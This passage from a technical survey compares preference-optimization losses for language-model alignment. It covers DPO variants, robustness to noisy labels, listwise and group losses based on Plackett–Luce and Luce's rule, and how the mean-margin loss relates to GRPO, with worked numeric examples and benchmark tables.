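Subtracting a positive offset $\gamma$ from the margin inside the log-sigmoid keeps the gradient larger as the margin grows. At a margin of 0.5, the gradient weight on a pair is 0.378 without an offset and 0.622 with an offset of 1. SimPO uses one offset for all pairs, usually between 0.5 and 1.5. Setting it to zero lowered the Mistral win rate from 21.5 to 16.8 percent, but only from 32.1 to 30.9 percent when training began from an instruction-tuned Mistral model. As the offset increased, the policy ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the chat win rate rose and then fell. R-DPO makes the offset depend on length, so a longer preferred response needs a smaller margin, which weakens the incentive to be wordy.

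Often the data show how much better one response is. A judge may have rated two answers 5 and 1, or 5 and 4, and DPO treats both pairs alike. ODPO, from Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, sets

$$\gamma=\alpha\,h\big(\text{rating}(y_w)-\text{rating}(y_l)\big),$$

where $h$ is an increasing function and $\alpha=0$ gives DPO. Under the Gumbel-noise account of Bradley–Terry, $\sigma(m-\gamma)$ is the probability that the judge perceives a gap larger than $\gamma$, rather than any gap above zero. Amini and colleagues reused the DPO paper's film-review experiment, which plots reward against KL divergence. Among the runs that no other run beat on both measures, ODPO accounted for all of them with 5,000 or 10,000 pairs and two-thirds with 7,500.

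Other methods estimate the gap during training or with a separate model, and they differ in which pairs they emphasise. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives clear pairs a larger required margin, $\gamma$, on the grounds that close pairs are more likely to have wrong labels. The method sets each pair's $\gamma$ by minimising the log-sigmoid loss plus a penalty that keeps the $\gamma$ values nearly equal. Lowering $\gamma$ reduces the loss most where the policy's margin is small or negative, so those pairs get lower values. The DPO version, γ-DPO, raised the length-controlled win rate by 1.0 to 2.8 points over DPO on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The standard error of a single win rate was 1.2 to 1.5 points, so the smaller gains may be noise.

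Margin-adaptive DPO does the opposite and pushes harder on close pairs, which Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, considers the most informative. A separate reward model first estimates the gap $h$ between the preferred and rejected responses, and the DPO loss for the pair is then multiplied by

$$w=\frac{\sigma(c\,h)}{\sigma(h)},$$

with $c$ above 1 for close pairs and below 1 for clear ones. Suppose $c=4$. A close pair with $h=0.5$ gets a weight of 1.41. If the label contradicts the reward model, so that $h=-0.5$, the weight is only 0.32. On close pairs the method therefore also discounts labels that the reward model disputes, which Sun and colleagues' method cannot do because it has no reward model.

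Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. When a judge model compared summaries of 1,000 held-out posts, margin-adaptive DPO's win rate against DPO exceeded its loss rate by 31 to 35 percentage points. Most of the gain came from amplifying the close pairs. Damping the clear pairs did less, which may be because Rho sets $w=1$ for labels that contradict the reward model by more than a threshold, to keep the gradient stable. For a pair with a true gap of 3, a threshold of 2 and $c=0.5$, Rho's analysis, which omits this rule, gives a target margin of 1.5. With the rule, the loss is lowest at 2.85, so the damping barely changes the target.

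### A loss with a finite optimum

Changing the offset does not give the log-sigmoid a stopping point. If the preferred response wins a fraction $q$ of the comparisons, the average DPO loss is

$$-q\log\sigma(m)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-m),$$

which is lowest at $m=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. As $q$ approaches 1, this margin grows without limit, which is why the loss has no finite optimum when one response always wins. The best policy then gives the rejected response zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$.

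Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that unanimous judgments are common in small samples. If judges prefer A to B 80 percent of the time, three judges will all choose A about 51 percent of the time. They argue that two-stage RLHF suffers less in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise.

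Their alternative, IPO, maximises the probability of beating a response from a fixed distribution, minus the usual KL penalty with strength $\tau$. RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds of winning, which have no upper limit, while a probability cannot exceed 1. Write $g$ for the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, which is DPO's margin before multiplication by $\beta$. Azar and colleagues derive a squared loss whose target for $g$ is $1/\tau$ when the first response wins and 0 when it loses. Counting the pair in both orders gives

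$$\left(g-\frac1\tau\right)^2+(-g-0)^2=2\left(g-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2+\text{constant},$$

so the loss for a pair is $\left(g-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$. With $\beta=\tau=0.1$, the best values of $g$ for a single pair of responses are:

| Share of comparisons won | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 29.4 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no finite optimum | 5.0 |

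*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* notes that IPO, like DPO, limits only the change in the odds between the two responses, not the change in either response's own probability. IPO also does not guarantee that the model will make the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO's target log-odds are the reference model's log-odds plus a constant. At $\tau=0.1$ this constant is 5, so if the reference model makes the rejected response more than $e^5$ (about 148) times as likely as the preferred one, the rejected response is still more likely at IPO's target.

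IPO's finite optimum has rarely helped on chat benchmarks. In all four of Meng and colleagues' setups, IPO's length-controlled win rate was 3.3 to 6.5 points below DPO's. One possible reason is that limited training already keeps DPO's margins finite. Another is that IPO gives every pair the same target margin, and its squared loss penalizes any margin above it.

### Training without pairs

KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each response. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) traces it to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO keeps DPO's score $u$ and compares it with a baseline $z$, which is $\beta$ times the average KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. The loss is

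$$\lambda_w\,[1-\sigma(u-z)]\ \text{ for a good response},\qquad \lambda_l\,[1-\sigma(z-u)]\ \text{ for a bad one}.$$

KTO suits thumbs-up ratings, or a checker that passes or fails individual attempts at a problem. With $\lambda_w=1$, a good response has a gradient weight of 0.25 when its score is at the baseline and 0.018 when its score is 4 above or below it, whereas DPO gives a pair with a margin of −4 a weight of 0.982. KTO therefore limits the influence of responses that the policy scores very differently from their labels, which helps when the label is wrong but slows learning when it is right.

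### Controlling the strength of the signal

β-DPO changes $\beta$ from batch to batch. Its rule, as Rho describes it, is

$$\beta_{\text{batch}}=\beta\,[1+k(\bar g-g_0)],$$

where $\bar g$ is the batch's average difference in log-ratios, $g_0$ is a threshold and $k$ lies between 0 and 1. The reason is that clear pairs do better with a high $\beta$ and close pairs with a low one. In results that Fan and colleagues reproduce from the β-DPO paper, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lifted the win rate on clear pairs from 7 to 31 percent and lowered it on close pairs from 43 to 33. The rule can misfire. With $k=0.6$ and an average 2 below the threshold, $\beta$ becomes negative and training favours the rejected responses.

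LSC-DPO moves $\beta$ in the other direction. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, aim to stop the weight $\sigma(-m)$ from fading as margins grow. After each step they update

$$\beta_{\text{new}}=\beta\,\exp[-\eta(\beta\bar g-z^*)],$$

which lowers $\beta$ when the average margin exceeds a target $z^*$. The constant $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment.

LSC-DPO does not necessarily make the overall push stronger. Suppose $\bar g=20$ and the target is 0.5. At a fixed $\beta$ of 0.1, the weight is 0.119 and the push on the log-probabilities, $\beta\sigma(-m)$, is 0.012. LSC-DPO lowers $\beta$ to 0.025, which raises the weight to 0.378 but reduces the push to 0.009. The clearer effect is that pairs are weighted more evenly. At $\beta=0.1$, a pair with $g=0$ has 28 times the weight of a pair with $g=40$; at 0.025, it has less than twice the weight. Qu and colleagues measured a smaller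 average gradient under LSC-DPO than under DPO, which fits this account. They fine-tuned two base models and then trained them on the same preference data with each method. For Llama 3 8B, the length-controlled win rate was 22.7 percent with LSC-DPO and 19.2 percent with DPO. For Qwen3 8B, the rates were 22.1 and 17.2 percent. Preset schedules for $\beta$ reached at most 20.3 percent on the Llama model.

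ξ-DPO tackles a practical problem with SimPO: $\beta$ and $\gamma$ interact, so developers have to search over both. Fan and colleagues replace the margin with a ratio,

$$\rho=\frac{a_w-a_l}{|a_w+a_l|},$$

which always lies between −1 and 1 and does not depend on $\beta$. For average log-probabilities of −0.163 and −0.223, the ratio is 0.16. The loss is the squared distance from $\rho$ to a target $\xi$, with almost no penalty for exceeding the target. Developers set $\xi$ from the initial policy's own ratios, at the 95th percentile for data with small gaps and the 99.9th for data with large ones.

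In four setups, ξ-DPO's length-controlled win rate was 1.9 to 3.3 points higher than SimPO's, but in one of them AlphaDPO, a SimPO variant with an adaptive margin, beat ξ-DPO. When Fan and colleagues restored the full penalty for exceeding the target, the win rate in one setup fell from 57.5 to 21.7 percent, below the untrained model's 24.0 percent. IPO has the same two-sided penalty but uses a different score, so this result is only indirect evidence about it.

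Reliability-weighted DPO addresses wrong labels directly. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a reliability $\omega$ between 0 and 1 and model the probability of the recorded label as

$$\omega\,\sigma(m)+(1-\omega)\,\sigma(-m).$$

A reliability $\omega$ of 1 gives DPO, 0.5 makes the pair uninformative, and 0 reverses the label. Training starts with ordinary DPO, then alternates between updating the reliabilities and updating the policy. A penalty keeps $\omega$ at 1 unless the policy clearly contradicts the label.

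Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 comparisons and flipped up to 30 percent of the labels. They measured win rates against DPO trained on the original labels:

| Labels flipped | DPO | rDPO, given the flip rate | PLC-DPO | Reliability-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 | – | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| 10% | 45.9 | 49.4 | 53.7 | 53.4 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 40.0 | 54.0 | 55.1 |

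PLC-DPO, an earlier method that mixes each pair's loss with the loss for the reversed pair, did equally well within the variation between runs. Reliability weighting detected only about 30 percent of the flipped labels, and at least half of the pairs it flagged were correctly labelled. It also beat DPO when no labels were flipped, so part of its advantage must come from something other than detecting flipped labels. Luo and colleagues prove that if right and wrong labels are equally likely beforehand, even a perfect model of the preferences misjudges a single label with probability $1/(1+e^{|m|})$, where $m$ is the true margin. At a margin of 1, this probability is 27 percent.

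### Is any variant reliably better?

Most of these papers report that their own method performs best. Several also use the older variants as baselines, so the original claims for those variants can be checked against results from other papers. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

| Method | Meng and colleagues, Llama 3 8B base | Qu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B base | Qu and colleagues, Qwen3 8B base | Sun and colleagues, Llama 3 8B Instruct |
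|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 19.2 | 17.2 | 46.8 |
| SimPO | 22.0 | 19.7 | 16.8 | 54.3 |
| R-DPO | 17.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 47.9 |
| β-DPO | – | 16.6 | 16.4 | 48.2 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 16.9 | 17.2 | 34.9 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 8.6 | 14.9 | 38.3 |
| ORPO | 12.2 | 6.4 | 9.4 | 32.0 |

No variant beats DPO by a clear margin in every column. SimPO comes closest, but it scores slightly below DPO on Qwen3. β-DPO scores higher than DPO in one study and lower in another. Meng and colleagues tuned every baseline and still concluded that many variants had no advantage over standard DPO.

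The experiments behind the first two columns are nearly the same. Both fine-tune the same base model on the same dialogues and then train it on the same preference dataset. Yet SimPO leads DPO by 3.8 points in one column and 0.5 in the other, and the scores for IPO and ORPO each differ by 5.8 points between the columns. Differences in tuning and implementation can therefore change scores by more than the gains reported for new variants.

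## Losses for groups of responses

Nearly all the losses so far compare two responses. Suppose instead that a policy writes eight responses to a prompt and a judge rates them from 1 to 10. Partway through training they have these scores:

| Response | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's rating | 10 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Score $u$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

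Pairwise training would typically keep only A and H. Their margin is 2, so the loss is just 0.127. The loss does not reflect that the policy scores D above C, although the judge rated C higher.

Group losses use all eight responses. Many of them only require dividing the responses into positives, $P$, and negatives, $N$, without ranking them within either set. *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) compares four such losses. In the example, A, B and C are the positives because their ratings are above the average of 5, and the other five are the negatives. The numbers of positives and negatives are $k$ and $n$, and their sum is $G$. The scores are DPO's unless stated otherwise.

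### Averaging scores or averaging comparisons

The mean-margin loss replaces each group with its average score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}}=-\log\sigma(\bar u_P-\bar u_N).$$

The averages here are 0.5 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.8 and the loss is 0.371. This loss applies the Bradley–Terry model to two imaginary responses, one for each group, whose rewards equal the group averages. DMPO, a method for recommender systems, uses this loss with a single positive response.

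The all-pairs loss keeps the responses separate and averages the pairwise loss over every combination of a positive and a negative:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}}=\frac{1}{kn}\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in N}-\log\sigma(u_i-u_j).$$

There are 15 such pairs, and their average loss is 0.416. The pair of C and D, which the policy ranks in the wrong order, has the largest loss, 0.974. The average of the 15 margins is 0.8, the same as the mean margin. Because the log-sigmoid loss is convex, the average of the losses is at least the loss at the average margin, so the all-pairs loss is never lower than the mean-margin loss.

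The two losses respond differently to uneven scores within a group. If A's score rises by 1 and C's falls by 1, the mean-margin loss stays at 0.371, while the all-pairs loss rises to 0.546 because C now scores below more of the negatives.

The all-pairs loss treats the 15 comparisons as independent Bradley–Terry judgments, but the judge gave only eight ratings, so a wrong rating of C makes five of the 15 pairs wrong. If a full ranking is available, the loss can also include pairs within each group, for a total of 28. With one positive and one negative response, both losses reduce to the ordinary pairwise loss.

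### Rankings and the Plackett–Luce model

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to complete orderings. It pictures a judge who picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, a response's chance of being picked is its softmax share among the responses that remain. If the responses are numbered from best to worst, the probability of the ordering and the resulting ranking loss are

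$$P(y_1\succ\dots\succ y_G)=\prod_{i=1}^{G}\frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{G}e^{u_j}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big[\text{LSE}(u_i,\dots,u_G)-u_i\big].$$

In the example, the probability of picking A first is 0.283, the probability of then picking B from the remaining seven is 0.240, and the probability of picking C next is 0.191. The whole ordering has a probability of about 0.0005 and a loss of 7.67. If all 40,320 orderings were equally likely, the loss would be 10.60. With two responses, the last factor is always 1 and the first is the Bradley–Terry probability, so the loss is again the DPO loss.

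Rafailov and colleagues included a Plackett–Luce version of DPO in their original paper. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (2023) introduced PRO, which also works down the ranking, contrasting the best response with all the others, then the second best with those below it. The two methods share the Plackett–Luce form but use different rewards, as *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024) points out. PRO takes its scores from the policy itself. Leng and colleagues also place Listwise Preference Optimization (LiPO) in this family.

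The PRO paper distinguishes its method from the classical use of Plackett–Luce, in which statisticians estimate one strength for each item from many rankings of the same items. In language-model training, each prompt has its own candidate responses, so the policy must learn scores that generalise to responses outside the data.

Ranking losses need the most detailed labels. The difference between ratings of 4 and 3 may be noise, yet the step that ranks E above F, G and H contributes 0.948 to the loss, about as much as the step that ranks D above E, F, G and H. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, object that reliable full rankings are expensive and may make alignment brittle. Ranking losses also penalize good responses such as B and C, which are in the denominator of the first step, so that step lowers their probabilities while raising A's. *Permutative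 Preference Alignment* warns that treating one of two high-quality responses as a negative can harm the text a model generates.

### One positive against many negatives

Some datasets have one good response and several worse ones for each prompt, with no ranking among the worse ones. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024) developed S-DPO for this case in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*. Their prompts list the items a user has chosen in the past. The positive response is the title of the item the user chose next, and the negatives are titles sampled at random.

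They derive the loss by adding up the Plackett–Luce probabilities of every ordering that begins with the positive. Each of these orderings has the same first factor. The remaining factors, added over all possible orders of the negatives, sum to one. This leaves

$$\frac{e^{u_w}}{e^{u_w}+\sum_{j\in N}e^{u_j}}=\sigma\big(u_w-\text{LSE}(u_N)\big),$$

where $u_N$ stands for the scores of all the negatives. The one-against-many loss is the negative log of this probability. For A against the five negatives, the probability is 0.391 and the loss is 0.938. With one negative, the log-sum-exp is just that negative's score, and S-DPO becomes DPO.

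Multiplying A's five Bradley–Terry win probabilities would give only 0.268, because it treats the comparisons as independent. Under the Gumbel-noise account of Bradley–Terry, the same random error in A's perceived reward applies in every comparison. If A beats D, the error was probably favourable, which makes A more likely to beat E as well.

Leng and colleagues extend the loss to several positives by averaging:

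$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{one-many}}=\frac1k\sum_{i\in P}-\log\sigma\big(u_i-\text{LSE}(u_N)\big).$$

Its value in the example is 1.288. Each term contains only one positive, so A, B and C do not compete with one another as they do in a ranking loss.

### Matching a target distribution

Ranking responses by their ratings discards how far apart the ratings are. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces InfoNCA, a loss that keeps this information by turning the ratings into a target distribution over the responses.

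The derivation starts from a guessing problem. One of the $G$ responses came from the best RLHF policy, $\pi^*$, and the reference model wrote the others. The probability that response $i$ is the odd one out is proportional to $\pi^*(y_i)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)$, because the reference model's probabilities for the other responses can be written as a common product divided by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)$. By the formula for the best policy, this ratio is proportional to $e^{r_i/\alpha}$, where $r_i$ is the response's reward and $\alpha$ is the strength of the KL penalty. InfoNCA trains the softmax of the scores to match these probabilities:

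$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{G}t_i\log\text{softmax}(u)_i,\qquad t_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}.$$

With the judge's ratings as rewards and $\alpha=2$, the targets are 0.561 for A, 0.206 for B, 0.125 for C and 0.107 for the other five combined. The loss is 1.594. It is lowest when every score equals $r_i/\alpha$ plus the same constant, so A's score should exceed B's by exactly 1. The minimum loss is 1.300, which is the entropy of the targets. The InfoNCA paper incorrectly gives this minimum as zero.

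The target gives the loss a finite optimum, which the other group losses lack when the labels always agree. It also makes the loss depend on the scale of the ratings. Doubling every rating changes the target odds of A against B from 2.7 to 7.4, even though the judge's order stays the same. Gupta and colleagues therefore consider such methods sensitive to noisy or badly calibrated rewards. The paper's theorem assumes $\beta=1$. With DPO's scores at another $\beta$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/(\alpha\beta)}$, so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both control how far it moves from the reference model.

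As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the target becomes one-hot, with all its weight on the response with the highest rating. The loss is then the first step of the ranking loss, which compares A with the other seven responses, and its value is 1.261. With two responses, the loss is exactly DPO's when the target is one-hot, but not otherwise. For example, with ratings of 10 and 8 and $\alpha=2$, the targets are 0.731 and 0.269, and the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.

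Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, describe many preference losses as classification problems with hard or soft labels. DPO and its Plackett–Luce version use hard labels with cross-entropy, while other methods soften the labels by a fixed amount or derive them from ratings.

### The set loss

Unlike the losses described so far, Multi-Preference Optimization (MPO), which Gupta and colleagues first called SWEPO, compares the two groups as wholes without averaging. It uses a single choice among all the responses and needs only their division into positives and negatives. When ratings are available, Gupta and colleagues put the responses rated above the prompt's average in the positive group. A weighted version, W-MPO, also uses each rating's distance from the average.

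The choice model is Luce's choice rule, which gives each option a probability proportional to its strength. Let the strength of a response be $e^{u}$ and draw one response from the whole group. The chance that it is a positive is

$$P(\text{positive})=\frac{\sum_{i\in P}e^{u_i}}{\sum_{i\in P}e^{u_i}+\sum_{j\in N}e^{u_j}},$$

and the set loss is the negative log of this chance.

To put the loss in log-sigmoid form, divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the positives' sum. This gives

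$$P(\text{positive})=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{\sum_{j\in N}e^{u_j}}{\sum_{i\in P}e^{u_i}}}.$$

By the definition of log-sum-exp, each sum is the exponential of its group's log-sum-exp, so the ratio in the denominator equals

$$e^{\text{LSE}(u_N)-\text{LSE}(u_P)}=e^{-[\text{LSE}(u_P)-\text{LSE}(u_N)]}.$$

The whole expression is then the logistic function of the difference in brackets, and

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{set}}=-\log P(\text{positive})=-\log\sigma\big(\text{LSE}(u_P)-\text{LSE}(u_N)\big).$$

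The exponentials of the scores sum to 5.367 for the positives and 4.230 for the negatives, so the chance of drawing a positive is 5.367/9.597, or 0.559. The two log-sum-exps, 1.680 and 1.442, differ by 0.238, and $\sigma(0.238)$ is also 0.559. Both calculations give a loss of 0.581. With one response in each group, each log-sum-exp is a single score and the set loss is DPO's loss. With one positive and several negatives, it is the one-against-many loss.

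The draw is a modelling device, and the policy does not generate responses in these proportions. The strength $e^u$ equals $(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})^\beta$, so it measures how a response's probability under the policy differs from its probability under the reference model. If $\beta=1$ and the responses come from the reference model, however, the fraction is a standard importance-sampling estimate of the probability that the policy generates a positive response. A smaller $\beta$ shrinks the differences in strength between responses.

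The initial loss depends on how many positives and negatives are in the group. When training starts from the reference model, every score is zero, so a group with three positives and five negatives has a 3/8 chance of drawing a positive. Its loss is 0.981, compared with 0.693 for any pair in DPO. With seven positives and one negative, the loss would be only 0.134 before any training.

Luce's rule also counts near-copies as separate responses. Adding an exact copy of A to the example would raise the chance of a positive from 0.559 to 0.657, although the policy would be no better. Every loss here that adds exponentials has the same problem.

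### Several positives that must all win

The set loss requires only that one draw be a positive. A stricter requirement is that every positive outrank every negative, with no required order within either group. *Mult-DPO* (Zhu, Steck and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for recommender systems, where a user may like several items.

The Plackett–Luce model gives an exact probability that the $k$ positives take the top $k$ places in any order, but calculating it directly means summing the probabilities of all $k!$ orders. Ten positives require 3,628,800 terms. An equivalent formula needs about $2^k$ terms, or 1,024 for ten positives, but the number of terms still grows exponentially with $k$.

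Mult-DPO replaces the ranking with $k$ independent draws from the whole group, each in proportion to $e^u$. The probability it uses is the chance of drawing every positive exactly once and no negative. Its negative log is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mult}}=-\sum_{i\in P}u_i+k\,\text{LSE}(u_P,u_N)-\log k!,$$

where the log-sum-exp runs over all the responses. The last term is constant and does not affect training. With one positive, the loss is S-DPO's, and with one negative as well, it is DPO's.

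Zhu and colleagues prove that Mult-DPO's loss is never below the exact Plackett–Luce loss and exceeds it by at most

$$(k-1)\log\left(1+\frac{\sum_{i\in P}e^{u_i}}{\sum_{j\in N}e^{u_j}}\right).$$

In the example, the exact loss is 2.79 and Mult-DPO's is 3.49. The difference of 0.70 is within the bound of 1.64. The Mult-DPO paper recommends using more or harder negatives to tighten the bound, since these increase the sum in the denominator.

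The approximation becomes worse as training succeeds. As the negatives' strength falls to almost nothing, the exact loss approaches zero, but Mult-DPO's loss does not, because independent draws can still pick the same positive twice. With three positives, Mult-DPO's loss cannot fall below 1.50, and it reaches that value only when the three have equal scores. Apart from the constant, Mult-DPO's loss is $k$ times InfoNCA's loss with a target shared equally among the positives.

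For graded feedback, Zhu and colleagues apply the same idea repeatedly, first comparing the top level with all lower levels, then the next level with those below it.

Apart from the losses based on averages, and InfoNCA with soft targets, the group losses can all be matched to events in a Plackett–Luce ranking. For the eight responses, the events have these probabilities:

| Loss | Event | Probability |
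|---|---|---|
| Set loss | One of A, B and C ranks first | 0.559 |
| One-against-many, for A | A ranks above all five negatives | 0.391 |
| InfoNCA with a one-hot target | A ranks first of all eight | 0.283 |
| Exact loss that Mult-DPO approximates | A, B and C take the top three places, in any order | 0.061 |
| Ranking loss | All eight are in the judge's order | 0.0005 |

### DGPO: a set loss with extra parts

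*DGPO* (2026) combines the set loss with a score like SimPO's, so it has no reference model. It is meant to make a model's reasoning fit the direction of the question. For each of 817 mathematics problems, a model writes a reversed version, which might give the answer and ask for one of the original quantities. Another model then writes three solutions to each version. Each version's own solutions are its positives and the other version's solutions are its negatives, so the negatives are mostly correct solutions to a different question.

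A small extra network estimates the probability $d$ that a solution fits its prompt. It predicts a Beta distribution, a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, whose mean is $d$ and whose variance $v$ indicates the uncertainty. Write $a$ for the average log-probability per token. The scores are

$$u^+=\frac{a}{\tau^+}+\log d-v\ \text{ for a positive},\qquad u^-=\frac{a}{\tau^-}+\log(1-d)-v\ \text{ for a negative},$$

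where $\tau^+$ and $\tau^-$ are temperatures. The loss then multiplies each group's log-sum-exp by the group's temperature and the difference by a scaling factor $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DGPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\lambda\big[\tau^+\,\text{LSE}(u^+)-\tau^-\,\text{LSE}(u^-)\big]\Big).$$

This has the form of the set loss only if $\lambda\tau^+=\lambda\tau^-=1$, as with temperatures of 0.5 and a scaling factor of 2. In general, if $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the two groups' sums of exponentials, the probability inside the log is

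$$\frac{(S^+)^{\lambda\tau^+}}{(S^+)^{\lambda\tau^+}+(S^-)^{\lambda\tau^-}}.$$

For sums of 3 and 1, this probability is 0.75 when both powers are 1, which is also the chance of drawing a positive in a single draw under Luce's rule. It no longer matches that rule when both powers are 0.5, which gives 0.63, or when both are 2, which gives 0.90.

When each group has one response, the temperatures in DGPO's likelihood terms cancel, leaving $\lambda(a_w-a_l)$ plus an adjustment for consistency and uncertainty. DGPO therefore reduces to SimPO's pairwise loss, not DPO's, with $\beta=\lambda$ and a required margin that varies with the pair.

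The consistency weight gives each negative a factor of $1-d$ in the sum of exponentials, so a negative that the extra network scores as consistent has little influence. Training this network on the contrastive loss raises $d$ for positives, as intended, but also for negatives, because that lowers the loss by shrinking their sum. A separate penalty counteracts this by pulling $d$ towards 1 for positives and towards 0 for negatives.

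### GRPO and the mean-margin loss

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) comes from reinforcement learning and is widely used to train reasoning models. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, and each response's *advantage* is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

GRPO raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative advantages. Unlike PPO, it does not train a second network to estimate the expected reward. *AMIR-GRPO* (Yari and Koto, 2026) gives the full objective. It multiplies the advantage by each token's probability ratio, which is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated the response. It also clips the ratio to limit each update and includes a KL penalty.

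The connection to group losses appears when rewards are 1 or 0 and the KL penalty is left out. If the policy makes only one update on each batch of new responses, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect, as *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) explains. Let $k$ of the $G$ responses be right and $n$ wrong. The mean reward is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{kn}/G$, so the advantages are

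$$A_{\text{right}}=\sqrt{\frac nk},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac kn}.$$

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of response $i$'s log-probability, with averages $\bar g_P$ over the right answers and $\bar g_N$ over the wrong ones. GRPO's gradient for the group is

$$\frac1G\left[k\sqrt{\frac nk}\,\bar g_P-n\sqrt{\frac kn}\,\bar g_N\right]=\frac{\sqrt{kn}}{G}\,(\bar g_P-\bar g_N).$$

Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, prove this result, and *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) puts the GRPO objective in an equivalent form as a sum over all pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Differentiating the mean-margin loss and taking a step downhill gives

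$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}}=\beta\,\sigma\big(-(\bar u_P-\bar u_N)\big)\,(\bar g_P-\bar g_N).$$

For a given group and policy, the GRPO and mean-margin updates point in the same direction but differ in size. Each is the difference between the average log-probability gradients of the right and wrong answers, multiplied by a factor. With three right answers and five wrong ones, the GRPO advantages are 1.29 and −0.77, and the factor is 0.484. For the mean-margin loss at $\beta=0.1$ and a margin of 0.8, the factor is 0.031.

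The match depends on how GRPO averages over tokens. The original version averages within each response first, so its update direction matches that of a mean-margin loss with length-normalised scores. It therefore penalises each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. A common later version, from DAPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, and its update direction matches that of a mean-margin loss with DPO's usual scores.

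Truong and colleagues prove that the DPO and GRPO gradients are both positively weighted sums of the same pairwise differences. They conclude that DPO has an equivalent optimisation direction to GRPO with less computation, but the directions can differ when the weights do. The mean-margin loss avoids this problem within one group because it has a single weight, though its gradient can still point in a different direction from GRPO's across a batch of prompts.

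Their weights depend on different things. GRPO's factor depends only on how many answers are right. The mean-margin factor depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model and shrinks as the margin grows. Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, has yet another set of weights:

| Right answers out of eight | 1 or 7 | 2 or 6 | 3 or 5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
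| GRPO | 0.331 | 0.433 | 0.484 | 0.500 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.109 | 0.188 | 0.234 | 0.250 |
| Mean-margin loss at the start, divided by $\beta$ | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The first row equals the group's standard deviation and the second equals its variance. A group whose answers are all right or all wrong gives no gradient in GRPO. DAPO discards such groups, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* describes.

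### Is GRPO secretly DPO?

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO* that GRPO works because it contrasts right and wrong answers, in which case a group of two responses can be enough. The usual view is that a group should be large so that its average reward accurately estimates the expected reward.

Their explanation is that subtracting a wrong answer's gradient from a right answer's removes some of the noise the two share. Gradients from two answers to the same prompt probably have much in common, because the same model wrote both. They also prove that if the two gradients are positively correlated, subtracting a suitable multiple of the wrong answer's gradient reduces the variance. GRPO subtracts the average gradient of the wrong answers from that of the right answers, with equal weight on each. If the gradients have equal variances, this reduces the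 variance only when their correlation is above 0.5.

Variance alone understates the benefit, however, because subtraction also strengthens the signal. Let $p$ be the policy's chance of writing a right answer. The average of $g$ over its right answers is $\nabla\log p$, and over its wrong answers it is $\nabla\log(1-p)$. For newly written responses in a mixed group, the difference therefore has the expected value

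$$\mathbb{E}[\bar g_P-\bar g_N]=\nabla_\theta\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

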